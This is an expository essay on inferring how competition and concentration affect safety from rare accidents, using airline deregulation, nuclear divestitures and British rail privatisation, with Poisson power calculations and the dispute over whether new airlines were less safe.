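# Inferring the safety effects of market structure from rare catastrophic accidents

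## The question and the accident records used to answer it

Market structure means how many firms an industry has, how large they are, who owns them, and how freely they compete on price and enter the business. Since the 1970s economists have tried to find out whether it affects safety, and in particular whether an industry has fewer disasters when a few firms hold most of the market (concentration) or when many firms compete for it. Most of the evidence comes from airlines, nuclear power and railways, because governments changed the terms of competition in those industries within a few years and inspectors already kept records of what went wrong. The same question has lately come up about advanced AI, where a few companies compete hard and have only a short record of serious accidents to learn from.

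Catastrophic accidents are so rare that it is hard to infer from them how competition affects safety. A decade of records may contain a few or none, and a count of two or three is consistent with almost any view of that effect.

### Why people disagree before seeing any data

Critics of transportation deregulation worry that competition reduces safety. In *Transportation Deregulation and Safety*, Moses and Savage (1988) set out the critics' argument that price competition lowers profit margins, which leads firms to spend less on wages, training, maintenance and replacing old equipment. Competition may also lead a trucking company to set schedules that drivers can meet only by speeding, or an airline to pressure pilots to take off with faulty equipment.

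Open markets also let in new firms. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, notes that a firm pays for training and equipment at the start, while the benefit, avoided crashes, arrives by chance over many years. An inexperienced newcomer knows the cost but may badly misjudge the benefit. A dishonest one can pose as a careful carrier, charge a careful carrier's price, and leave before its customers find out. Shareholders of a firm close to bankruptcy can lose no more than they put in, so they may prefer to skimp on maintenance and gamble that no crash happens before the firm recovers. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, doubts that they always do so, because failing airlines tend to end in a merger and a recent crash lowers what a buyer will pay.

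Rose also lists the people who can penalize an unsafe airline. Insurers can raise its premiums, passengers can book with another airline, and pilots and flight attendants, who fly far more than any passenger, can resist cuts or demand higher pay for the risk. Passengers can switch only if there is a rival, which is central to the case for competition. A new airline with no reputation might even spend more on safety than it needs to, to build one.

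Customers mostly can't tell a safe airline from an unsafe one, though the argument above assumes they can. Moses and Savage (1990) note in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that crashes are so rare, and look so random across airlines, that they have little lasting effect on which airline people choose. In a book chapter on airline safety, Savage observes that airlines seldom compete openly on safety. If so, competition may reward visibly low fares but do little for maintenance, which almost no customers can see.

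In nuclear power, the argument is instead about lost output. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, give figures for an owner who sells at market prices. A typical two-reactor plant of 2,000 megawatts, selling at $60 per megawatt-hour, earns $120,000 for every hour it runs. Nearly all of that is profit, because fuel costs only about $7 per megawatt-hour and the staff are paid whether or not the reactors run. A safety problem that forces a long shutdown is therefore very expensive, which gives the owner good reason to prevent one. A shutdown hurts a utility much less if its regulator sets rates to cover its costs, because it can recover the loss from customers.

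But the same $120,000 an hour could tempt an owner to keep a reactor running when its engineers want to shut it down for inspection. Whether market prices improve or reduce safety depends on whether safety and steady operation go together or conflict, and theory alone doesn't settle that. Policymakers disagreed when utilities began to sell their reactors. Some expected the new owners to ignore safety, and others expected better management to improve it (Hausman 2014, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*).

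The same dispute arises over industries sheltered from competition. Firms that face no price competition may have more money to spend on safety. Before 1978, US airlines could not compete on fares, so they competed on service, with frequent flights and early replacement of aircraft, and some of that spending may have made flying safer. But a firm that no rival can undercut also has less reason to improve. Protected firms are also not always profitable. For much of the twentieth century, regulation kept US railroads from cutting prices to match trucks or closing lines that lost money. Savage describes how, by the 1960s, many were in financial trouble and were letting their track deteriorate.

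### Economic regulation and safety regulation

Economic regulation is government control of prices, routes or entry, and deregulation means removing it. Safety regulation is the rules and inspections meant to prevent accidents, and it can stay in force when economic regulation ends. The two can change independently, as they did for US railroads. In 1970 Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration power to make safety rules. The agency sorted track into six categories, each with its own maximum speed, and hired inspectors to enforce the standards. Ten years later Congress passed the Staggers Act, which loosened control over what railroads could charge.

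Moses and Savage, in their 1990 paper, write the relation as a formula:

S = f(E, B, C)

Here S is the resulting level of safety. E stands for the economic incentives a firm faces, including what customers will pay for safety, what safety costs to provide, insurance, and the form of competition. B is the government's system of standards, inspections and penalties. C is shared infrastructure, such as airports and air traffic control. Deregulation changes E, but if B or C changes in the same years, a rise or fall in S could come from any of them. Much of the work in this field goes into separating their effects.

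Few economists who study this argue that markets could do without safety regulation, because a firm that has a disaster bears only part of the cost. Stamolampros, writing on fuel prices, market concentration and airline safety, notes that an accident costs the airline far less than it costs society. The gap is wider for nuclear power. In a short article on the reactor sales, Hausman (2014) explains that the law limits an owner's liability after a catastrophe, which leaves the owner with too little private incentive to prevent one, regardless of who the owner is or how it sets its prices.

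### Three changes that researchers treat as experiments

Researchers cannot randomly assign industries to be competitive or concentrated, so they look for natural experiments, cases where a government changed the rules on a known date for reasons that had little to do with accidents. They compare accident records from after the change with those from before it or, where they can, with those of firms whose rules stayed the same.

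**US airline deregulation, 1978.** Until the late 1970s, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which routes airlines could fly and approved their fares. It began relaxing these controls in 1977, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. Supporters of the act wanted lower fares and more efficient airlines. New companies could enter the business far more easily, and airlines gained much more freedom to add or drop routes and set fares. Moses and Savage count 60 large jet airlines in 1978 and 148 in 1985, after which many merged. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its powers to regulate safety, and continued to certify airlines, set training and maintenance standards, and carry out inspections. But in 1978 it also revised the regulations for small aircraft, requiring some 4,000 existing operators to obtain new certificates as commuter airlines or air taxis.

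For four decades, regulated utilities owned every power reactor in the United States, and most of these utilities owned just one or two. State regulators set rates to cover the utilities' operating costs plus a return on investment, although at the end of 1990 sixty reactors also came under state schemes that rewarded good performance. In the late 1990s, several states opened wholesale electricity markets and pressed utilities to sell their power plants. By Davis and Wolfram's count, utilities sold 36 of the country's 103 reactors between 1999 and 2002, and another 12 between 2004 and 2007, to independent companies that sell power at market prices. Economists call these sales divestitures.

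The sales exposed reactors to market prices and also concentrated ownership, which had been dispersed. By 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. The sales are therefore a test of concentration as well as competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, continued to license and inspect all the reactors, including the 55 that utilities kept.

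**British rail privatisation, 1990s.** The state-owned British Rail ran both the track and the trains in Great Britain. Parliament passed the Railways Act in 1993, and the government then split British Rail into about a hundred companies and sold them or let contracts for their work. Railtrack took over the track, signals and stations in 1994, and private investors bought its shares in 1996. Private firms won 25 franchises to run passenger trains, three companies leased out the carriages and locomotives, and contractors maintained the track. Passenger firms competed mostly for the fixed-term franchises, and much less with other trains on the same line. The government kept control of some fares.

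The Health and Safety Executive and its Railway Inspectorate remained in charge of safety, but they worked differently because each operator now had to submit a written "safety case" explaining how it would control its risks. The British reform was quite unlike American rail deregulation, which left private railroads running trains on their own track. Britain's changes also affected the whole network within a few years, just as the 1978 Act affected the whole US airline industry, so neither case offers a large group of unaffected domestic firms for comparison.

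### What the records count

In the US aviation data, an accident is an event that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) uses this definition. The category includes both the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet in Washington and a flight on which a passenger without a seatbelt is seriously injured.

An incident is a hazardous event that stops short of an accident, such as an aircraft bumping a baggage cart on the ground. Airlines report most incidents themselves, so the count depends partly on how conscientiously they report. A near miss is an incident that almost became an accident, as when only a few seconds or a late turn keeps two airliners from colliding in flight.

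Comparing airlines of different sizes, or different years, requires a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of activity that could have produced an accident. The usual measure for airlines is departures, because most accidents happen during take-off or landing and a long flight adds little risk over a short one. The usual measure for nuclear plants is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year.

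The accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure, measured here in departures. World Airlines, a small US carrier, had two accidents between 1981 and 1985. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) gives its rate as more than 51 per million departures, while the next highest rate in the paper's sample of large airlines was 12.5. World's rate implies only about 39,000 departures in five years, and one fewer accident would have halved the rate. Rates for small airlines often vary this much, so a high one is weak evidence that the airline was careless.

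The economist Devra Golbe compared 11 large US airlines over two periods in the 1960s to see whether the more profitable ones were safer. She estimated that more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no relation. With 11 airlines and few accidents, this null result could mean that profit has no effect on safety or that there was too little data to detect one.

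The tail is the set of rarest and most severe outcomes. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, the worst accident in US domestic aviation at the time Rose wrote. An accident count includes the crash as a single event, equal to an injury to one unbelted passenger, even though it killed more people than years of ordinary accidents. For people whose main concern is disaster, the tail is most of what matters, but it also has the fewest records.

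### How few accidents there are

Between 1980 and 1986, the large US airlines in Rose's data had about three accidents per million departures. According to her 1987 paper, at most one in five accidents was fatal, which implies at most 0.6 fatal accidents per million departures. At those rates, an airline with 200,000 departures a year would average about twenty months between accidents and more than eight years between fatal ones.

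## Stating which effect is to be measured

Because catastrophic accidents are so rare, a researcher who wants to know whether competition makes an industry less safe has to specify which change in the market counts as competition. The researcher also has to specify whether the risk it may have affected is that of a flight, a firm, or everyone the industry can harm. Economists have chosen differently on both points, which explains some of their disagreements about safety.

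### Different treatments under one name

Economists have studied the effects of at least five different changes under the name of market structure: the end of price control, the entry of new firms, a change of owner, a fall in profits, and a rise in concentration. There is no reason to expect all of them to affect safety in the same direction.

Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* models two airlines under different rules. When a regulator fixes the fare, both airlines converge on a level of safety in the middle of what passengers want. When fares are free but both airlines have the same fixed level of safety, they undercut each other until neither earns a profit. When they can choose both fares and safety, they earn more if one offers more safety at a higher fare and the other less at a lower fare, because the difference reduces price competition. Savage sees little of this last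 pattern among mainstream airlines, since passengers can't tell which are safer. Still, the theory doesn't predict a single effect of freeing fares on safety.

Savage also points out that an airline sets its safety for the whole network, because the same crews, aircraft and mechanics serve many routes. Any pressure from routes where the airline has rivals therefore reaches its monopoly routes too, so the difference in accidents between the two kinds of route doesn't measure the effect of competition.

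Entry is hard to define even on its own. Rose notes in her 1991 survey that "entrants" in most studies include three quite different kinds of company: airlines started from nothing after deregulation, such as People Express; airlines that had already flown charters, such as World Airlines; and airlines that had already flown within one state, such as Pacific Southwest, which had served California since 1948. The economists Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 entrants with 20 established airlines over 1982–85 and could not show that the entrants were less safe. They counted Pacific Southwest as established but Southwest, which had also started out within one state, as an entrant.

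The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Most researchers who count all accidents find entrants no worse than established airlines, and one, Evans, put the entrants' accident rate at less than half that of established airlines. Barnett and Higgins instead measured a passenger's risk of death per flight. For 1979–86, they put it at one in 870,000 on entrants and one in 11.8 million on established airlines. But only three of their 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, each from a single crash.

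Comparing entrants with established airlines measures only the effect of being new. Even if the two groups turned out equally safe, that would not show that deregulation was harmless, because both were flying in a deregulated market and price competition could have made both less safe.

The reactor sales changed ownership, pricing and concentration at the same time, so comparing sold with unsold reactors gives the combined effect of all three changes. Isolating the effect of concentration requires further assumptions.

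### Why a study of profit is only half a study of competition

Many airline studies don't measure competition at all. They measure whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, on the theory that competition squeezes profits and squeezed airlines cut corners. That argument needs two numbers:

effect of competition on accidents, through profit = (effect of competition on profit) × (effect of profit on accidents)

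Rose's 1990 regressions link each extra percentage point of operating margin to roughly 1% fewer accidents, but they don't estimate how deregulation affected profitability. Rose notes in a footnote that a conclusion about deregulation would require that estimate too. One would also have to decide whether airlines had been spending too much or too little on safety before deregulation. Alfred Kahn, the economist who led the push for deregulation, suspected that regulated airlines overspent on quality, in which case some extra accidents could be acceptable.

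Suppose, for illustration, that deregulation lowered margins by three points. Rose's regression would then imply about 3% more accidents. Large US airlines made some 8 million departures a year in the mid-1990s and had about three accidents per million departures, or 24 a year, so the increase would be about 0.7 accidents a year. If deregulation had instead raised margins by three points, the regression would imply 0.7 fewer accidents a year. Rose's result is compatible with either change in margins.

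Deregulation's effect on profits is hard to estimate because a recession also contributed to airlines' losses in the early 1980s. Rose's estimate of how profits affect safety may not apply after deregulation. In a later review, *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, Savage (1999) notes that three-quarters of Rose's data come from before 1978. Her result might reflect the 1960s and 1970s, when richer airlines could buy the safer second generation of jets sooner. If so, it would tell us little about an airline in a price war in 1985.

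The two-step argument also assumes that accidents fall steadily as profits rise. Peter Madsen, who studies risk-taking in organisations, found a different pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to a summary by his university, BYU, risk was highest for airlines very close to their profit target and fell as they moved away from it in either direction. Each 10% deviation from the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. He found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents. Madsen attributes it to people taking more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realising it.

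In Madsen's estimates, the effect of a fall in profit depends on how the airline's profit initially compares with its target. An accident becomes about 7% less likely if competition pushes an airline from its target to 10% below it, but about 16% more likely if competition pushes an airline from 20% above its target down to the target. A straight line fitted to this hump-shaped relationship can slope up, slope down or be flat, depending on which airlines are in the sample, which may be why earlier studies contradicted each other.

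The hump's implications for a lasting change in competition are less clear. Airlines appear to judge their profits against their own recent past, so after a few years of low profit, the lower level could become the new target. Madsen thinks the pattern probably extends to nuclear power and mining, but he did not examine them.

Low profits may even prompt one kind of spending on safety. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* summarises research on how airlines worldwide changed their fleets after a crash that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, the less profitable increased their aircraft sales by 55% and the more profitable by 29%. The researchers think senior managers at a financially weak airline fear a second crash more because the company might not survive it. The researchers accept that safety tends to be worse at airlines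 with low profits, so these managers may be making up for cuts elsewhere.

Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines’ Safety Performance*, studies the industry as a whole instead of single airlines. He counted the accidents and serious incidents involving US airlines each month from June 1990 to December 2014, 1,628 in all, and related them to fuel prices, interest rates, stock-market volatility and concentration. A 10% rise in the price of jet fuel was associated with 8–9% more events three months later. In a typical month with five events, that is nearly one more every two months. He found no significant effect at shorter delays, and the estimates for no delay and a one-month delay were negative. He has a reason to prefer three months, since airlines take about that long to adjust to a shock, but a result that depends on the choice of delay deserves some caution.

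Stamolampros also tried to find out how fuel prices affect safety. Workplace-safety violations per inspection rose after fuel prices did, and more violations were associated with more accidents. Employees' online ratings of their airlines were not significantly associated with accidents. He concludes that fuel prices are more likely to affect safety through managers' decisions than through stress on staff. This supports the second step of the argument, from financial pressure to accidents, but higher fuel prices raise costs for every airline without changing how many airlines there are or how freely they compete.

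His measure of concentration is closer to this field's question. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of all firms' squared percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. In his data it ranged from 793 to 1,389, equivalent to about thirteen and seven equal airlines respectively. In his main model, a 1% rise in the index within a month was associated with about 2.8% fewer events. The 95% range runs from 5.6% fewer to 0.1% more, so the result just misses the usual threshold for significance, though it meets it in several of his alternative models.

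Taken at face value, this favours concentration. But Stamolampros relates the change in concentration in a given month to events in the same month, and an airline can hardly retrain its pilots or run down its maintenance that fast. So the figure probably isn't the long-run effect of having seven airlines rather than thirteen.

### Risk per flight, per firm and for society

Once the treatment is clear, the researcher has to choose what to divide by. Deregulation led many large airlines to leave small towns, and commuter airlines with smaller aircraft took over. Savage's 1999 review gives figures for how much riskier the commuter airlines were in 1992–96:

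| Measure | Large airlines | Commuter airlines (30 seats or fewer) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million departures | 2.98 | 4.41 | 1.5 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.34 | 1.06 | 3.1 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.26 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles | 0.27 | 1.56 | 5.8 |

The last ratio is misleading. Most of the danger comes at take-off and landing, so short trips look riskier per mile, and a commuter passenger travelled 240 miles on average while a passenger on a large airline travelled 990. The risk per boarding also needs adjusting. Where commuter airlines replaced jets, the average number of stops on the way fell from 0.59 to 0.30, so jet passengers had gone through 22% more take-offs. After that correction, the commuter trip was only about 20% riskier. This is the relevant ratio for someone in a small town who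 wants to know how the change affected their safety.

Risk per firm is a separate measure. If two airlines with 500,000 departures each merge, the merged company can expect twice as many accidents a year as either did before, though no passenger is in more danger. For the same reason, a small entrant with a high accident rate may add very little to the national total. Savage assumed that entrants had an accident rate 50% above that of established airlines, but because entrants made only 145,000 departures a year in total, this came to 1.3 extra deaths a year.

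That figure is one part of Savage's estimate of the effect of deregulation on air deaths. A second part covers airlines in financial trouble. Airlines recently in bankruptcy protection made about 960,000 departures a year. He applied Rose's regression to these departures, took their accident rate to be 14.8% higher, and arrived at 2.5 extra deaths. The largest part, 5.2 to 8 deaths, comes from commuter aircraft replacing jets. The total is between 9 and 12 deaths a year.

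The two-step argument lacks a number needed to attribute the 2.5 deaths to deregulation, so one has to assume that these airlines would have stayed financially healthy under regulation. That may be nearly right, since bankruptcies were rare before 1978, but Savage calls his own estimates crude.

The 9 to 12 deaths are far fewer than the estimated number of road deaths avoided because people flew instead of driving. In the late 1980s, US car travel killed 12.8 people per billion passenger-miles, compared with 0.27 for airline travel. Savage and Lance Bylow modelled car travel between cities from 1965 to 1988. They estimated that deregulation had lowered real fares by 8.6% and increased departures by 6.7%, and that these changes had cut car mileage by 2.2%. After allowing for the higher death rate on rural roads and for airline passengers, mostly aged 30 to 50, being safer drivers than average,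 they estimated that this prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year.

McKenzie and Warner had earlier made a far higher estimate, a reduction of 43 billion car miles and 1,700 deaths a year for 1979–85. Rose compared this with the growth in air travel. At two people to a car, 43 billion car miles is 86 billion passenger-miles, while airline traffic grew by about 140 billion passenger-miles from 1975 to 1985. Former drivers would have to account for most of that growth, a share she found implausibly large. She added that even a fifth of the effect would save over 300 lives a year, more than the number of US airline passengers killed in any of the previous ten years.

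Savage's figure of 200 to 300 deaths passes her test more easily. At the average death rate for cars, it corresponds to roughly 16 to 24 billion passenger-miles of driving, a small share of the growth in flying. The estimate still depends on a model of why people drive, but the total would have the same sign even if the true number were well below 200.

Deregulation may have made flying slightly more dangerous than it would otherwise have been and still have saved a couple of hundred lives a year by reducing road deaths. An aviation inspector deciding where to send staff needs to know the effect on the safety of flying, while a legislator deciding whether to bring back fare control needs to know the number of lives saved. A reader worried about disasters needs to know the effect on the chance that an airliner crashes with everyone aboard. A few hundred fewer road deaths, which come one or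 two at a time, do not reduce that chance.

### When one failure anywhere is the catastrophe

For some hazards, society's risk is the chance that any firm at all has a disaster. Suppose *n* firms each carry out a hazardous activity of their own, and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. A single firm gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the firms' failures are independent, so that one firm's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely, all of them get through with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is what remains:

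P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With ten firms at 1% each, the probability P of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. With two firms at 3% each, it is 1 − 0.97^2, or 5.9%, so the industry is safer with two firms even though each is three times as dangerous. The totals would match if the two firms were at about 4.9% each. When *p* is small, P is close to *n* times *p*, so cutting the number of firms to a fifth lowers P as long as the risk per firm rises less than about fivefold.

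This is why a study of risk per firm can give the wrong answer for such a hazard. Someone who compared the ten firms with the two would correctly conclude that the competitive firms were individually safer, but might then recommend the industry that was more dangerous overall.

Firms are rarely all alike, and when they differ, each has its own *p* in the product. In such an industry, whether any firm is reckless matters more than how many firms enter. For example, if nine careful firms each have *p* = 0.5% and one careless newcomer has *p* = 10%, the chance of a catastrophe is 14%, compared with about 4.4% without the newcomer.

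Which industry is safer can depend on the assumption that firms fail independently. Firms that buy from the same supplier, or copy each other's methods, may share a hidden flaw and fail together. In the extreme case, where all ten firms always fail together, the industry's yearly risk is 1%, the same as one firm's. If the two larger firms also fail only together, their industry's risk is 3%, so the ten firms are safer. Real industries lie somewhere between independence and this extreme, and accident records seldom contain enough failures to estimate where.

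The formula also holds *p* constant as *n* changes, but researchers are trying to find out whether *p* depends on *n*. Ten firms racing each other may each take more risk than either of two firms would.

Airlines don't fit the formula, because they divide up the same flights. If the market has 8 million departures a year and each has a 0.34-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, the expected number of fatal accidents is 2.7, whether ten airlines make 800,000 departures each or two make 4 million each. With fewer airlines, each one's yearly risk goes up in proportion to its flights. Market structure can therefore affect the total only by changing the risk of each flight or the number of flights. The formula suits cases where every firm repeats the whole hazardous activity for itself, as when several AI developers each build their own advanced system.

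Nuclear plants are like airlines in this respect. When one company buys ten reactors from ten utilities, ten reactors could still melt down. In the formula for the country's chance of a meltdown, *n* therefore has to be the number of reactors, and *p* the risk at each one.

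## Working out how much the accident count can show

Before collecting any data, a researcher can calculate how large an effect on safety would have to be to show up in the accident record. The calculation needs only the accident rate and the amount of exposure. For the worst accidents, the risk could usually double or triple and the count would probably look the same.

### Accidents as a Poisson count

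If accidents happen independently of one another and at a steady rate, the number in any period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Let μ be the expected number of accidents, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of exactly *k* accidents is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (0! counts as 1).

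In a Poisson distribution the average and the variance are both μ, so the standard deviation, the typical distance of a count from its average, is √μ. Large US airlines were expected to have 24 accidents a year in the mid-1990s. The standard deviation for that average is about 5, and any count from 15 to 34 would be unremarkable. With 2.7 fatal accidents expected a year, a year with none would occur about once in 15 to 17 years, as would a year with six or more, even if the risk of flying never changed.

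Real accidents don't follow the model perfectly. Airlines differ in their risks, and bad years can cluster. Between 1994 and 1996, five crashes killed everyone or nearly everyone aboard, a string that Savage calls highly unusual. If the variance is twice the average, a study needs twice as many accidents, so the requirements below are minimums. Deaths fit the model worst because they come in batches, and three crashes that kill 300 people give no more information about the crash rate than three that kill six.

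### How many accidents a comparison needs

Suppose two groups of firms have the same exposure. The expected number of accidents is μ in the baseline group and R × μ in the other, where R is the rate ratio. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power with a 5% two-sided test, which has a 5% chance of detecting a difference in either direction when there is none.

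The scatter of a Poisson count grows with its average, which complicates the comparison, but the square root of the count has a variance of about 1/4 whatever the average. CBU statistics Wiki's *A quick method for performing power analyses on Poisson counts* recommends this transformation for rough calculations and simulation for anything fancier. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. The difference between the square roots of the two counts averages √(Rμ) − √μ, which equals √μ × (√R − 1).
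2. Its variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so its standard deviation is about 0.71.
3. The test reports a difference when the result lies more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For 80% of results to pass that line, their average must lie another 0.84 beyond it, or 2.8 in all.
4. So √μ × (√R − 1) must equal 2.8 × 0.71, or 1.98. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

μ = 3.9 / (√R − 1)²

For a doubling of the accident rate, R is 2, √R − 1 is 0.414, and μ is about 23, so the baseline group needs about 23 accidents and the riskier group will have about 46. The table shows how many years it would take to reach these counts. For airlines, it uses the mid-1990s figures and a before-and-after comparison with equal periods. For reactors, it assumes two groups of 50, about the numbers that US utilities sold and kept, and an illustrative rate of one core-damage accident (in which the fuel overheats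 and starts to melt) per 10,000 reactor-years.

| Increase in the accident rate | Baseline accidents needed | Years of all US airline accidents | Years of fatal US airline accidents | Years for 50 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 23 | 1 | 9 | 4,600 |
| 50% | 78 | 3 | 29 | 15,600 |
| 20% | 430 | 18 | 160 | 86,000 |

Detecting a doubling of the reactor accident rate takes 23 accidents × 10,000 reactor-years per accident, or 230,000 reactor-years in each group, which would take 4,600 years to accumulate. No plausible improvement in the data would shorten that to the length of a career. For airlines, the total count can show a large change quickly, but a 50% rise in fatal accidents would take a generation to establish, and much else would change in that time.

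Even the total accident count is too small to detect small effects. Rose's estimate implies that a three-point fall in profit margins raises accidents by 3%. Detecting that rise by comparing two periods would require a baseline period with some 17,700 accidents, or about 740 years. Rose could look for the effect only because she had data on 35 airlines over three decades, and their margins differed by far more than three points.

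The formula assumes equal exposure. If the baseline group is much larger than the other, random variation in its accident count hardly matters, and the 3.9 falls to about 2. In that case μ is the number of accidents expected in the smaller group at the baseline rate.

The approximation also becomes rough below about ten accidents, where it is better to calculate the probabilities directly. If two groups have equal exposure and are equally safe, each accident is equally likely to occur in either. The chance that five accidents all occur in the same group is then 1 in 16, or 6%. With six it is 1 in 32, or 3%. So even if every accident occurs in one group, a two-sided 5% test needs at least six to find a difference.

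Over 20 years, 50 reactors accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, and at the illustrative rate the expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.1. For an 80% chance of at least six accidents among the sold reactors over that period, the expected number would have to be about eight, which is roughly 80 times the baseline. Eight meltdowns would make the danger obvious without a statistical test.

### What zero accidents can rule out

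The most common result in a study of catastrophes is zero accidents. If a group's expected number of accidents is μ, the Poisson probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to about 5% when μ is 3. So a group with no accidents probably had an expected number below 3, and dividing 3 by its exposure gives an upper limit on its accident rate. This is called the rule of three. It gives a one-sided 95% confidence limit; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would use 3.7 instead of 3.

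After 1,000 reactor-years without core damage, the upper limit on the accident rate is 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 333. That is 30 times the illustrative rate of 1 in 10,000. Fifty reactors would have to run for 600 years without an accident before the record alone showed that their rate was below the illustrative one. An analyst with other evidence, such as an engineering estimate, can combine it with the accident-free record using Bayes' rule.

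Airlines accumulate exposure much faster, but a clean record can still be weak evidence of safety. People Express made about 523,000 flights up to 1986 without a passenger death. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its fatal accident rate is 5.7 per million flights. Established airlines had a rate of about 0.22 per million, so People Express could have been 25 times as dangerous and still have had a one-in-twenty chance of no passenger deaths.

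When neither group has had an accident, the record puts no limit on the ratio of their accident rates. It gives an upper limit for each rate, but either rate could still be any multiple of the other.

### The dispute over new airlines

In *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*, Barnett and Higgins (1989) put the death risk per flight on entrants at twelve times that on the established trunk airlines, and call the difference statistically significant. This finding is a good test of these tools because it is based on three fatal accidents. To measure death risk per flight, Barnett and Higgins took the fraction of passengers who died on each flight, which is almost always zero, and averaged it over all flights. This average is the probability that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it.

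Higgins (1987), in *Airline Safety*, a master's thesis that Barnett supervised at MIT, shows an early version of the calculation for 17 entrants:

| Airline | Crash | Passengers who died | Fraction | Flights, 1979–86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Florida | January 1982 | 70 of 74 | 0.946 | 180,000 |
| World Airlines | January 1982 | 2 of 196 | 0.010 | 45,000 |
| Midwest Express | September 1985 | 31 of 31 | 1.000 | 11,000 |
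| The other 14 entrants | none | 0 | 0 | 1,436,000 |
| Total | | | 1.956 | 1,672,000 |

Dividing 1.956 by 1,672,000 gives one in 855,000. For established airlines, the thesis gives one in 10.6 million over 1977–86. This is slightly worse than the one in 11.8 million that Barnett and Higgins later published for 1979–86.

Higgins then asked how surprising this record would be if entrants had been as safe as established airlines. At the established airlines' rate of one major crash per 10.6 million flights, the entrants' 1.67 million flights would produce 0.158 major crashes on average. The Poisson formula gives an 85.4% chance of none and a 13.5% chance of one, which leaves about a 1% chance of two or more. Entrants had two crashes in which nearly everyone died, so it looks unlikely that they were as safe as established airlines.

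But the conclusion is sensitive to a single crash. Without the Midwest Express crash, entrants would have had only one major crash. The probability of at least one at the established carriers' rate is 15%, which is not statistically significant. Higgins also left out an Arrow Air crash of December 1985 because the flight was a military charter. Including it as a third crash would cut the probability to about 0.1%.

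An interval shows the uncertainty more fully than a test does. For three observed events, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. If the true average were 0.6, three or more events would happen only 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer if it were 8.8. Higgins's tables list five fatal accidents on established airlines in about 31 million flights over 1979–86. At that rate, the expected number for entrants would be 0.27. This gives entrants a fatal accident rate between 2.3 and 32 times that of established airlines, with a best estimate of 11. Allowing for chance in the five accidents as well widens the range to between 1.7 and 57 times.

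So a very large effect can show up in just three accidents. Even at the bottom of the range, entrants were substantially more dangerous per flight, though the record is consistent with anything from less than twice the risk to fifty times the risk.

That result holds only for one list of entrants. Higgins counted airlines that began scheduled flights after October 1978, plus any existing jet airline that had since grown at least fivefold. Of the four airlines that had flown within a single state before deregulation, only Air Florida passed the growth test. Southwest just missed, growing 4.8-fold from about 29,000 flights in 1977 to 140,000 in 1981. If Southwest had been on the list and had merely kept up its 1981 pace until 1985, it would have added about 860,000 flights and no deaths, and the entrants' risk would have been about one in 1.3 million instead of one in 855,000.

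Removing World Airlines, the former charter company, from the list of entrants would barely change their death risk per flight, because only two of the 196 passengers died in its crash. Removing it matters more in a count of fatal accidents, because World had one of the entrants' three. With two accidents, the 95% confidence interval starts at 0.24, just below the 0.26 expected at the established airlines' rate, so the difference is narrowly short of significance in a two-sided 5% test.

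Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, used a broader group of "other jet carriers" that included the former charter and intrastate airlines. They compared it with the trunk airlines, the main interstate carriers since the 1930s, and with the local service airlines, which the government had licensed from 1944 to connect smaller towns. Their rates for 1979–85 are:

| Measure | Trunk airlines | Local service airlines | Other jet carriers |
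|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Serious-injury accidents per million departures | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Minor accidents per million departures | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.51 |
| Passenger deaths per million boardings | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The entrants' fatal accident rate is four times that of the established airlines, rather than eleven times, but it is based on the same three crashes. Oster (2012), in *Airline Safety After Deregulation*, identifies them as the World, Midwest Express and Air Florida crashes. At 0.90 accidents per million departures, three accidents correspond to about 3.3 million departures, twice as many as in Higgins's list. Most of the change in the ratio comes from adding airlines that flew a lot and had no fatal crash.

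Oster also splits the group in two. Former intrastate and charter airlines had 0.50 fatal accidents per million departures, and wholly new ones had 1.49. This difference is weak evidence that inexperience is dangerous, because the rates correspond to only one accident and two accidents. The ranking also depends on where Air Florida is placed. It had flown within Florida before 1978, but the former intrastate and charter group has so few deaths that Oster must have counted it as a new airline. Moving it to the other group would reverse the ranking. Oster concludes that small numbers make the effect of entrants hard to assess, although he sees no large effect.

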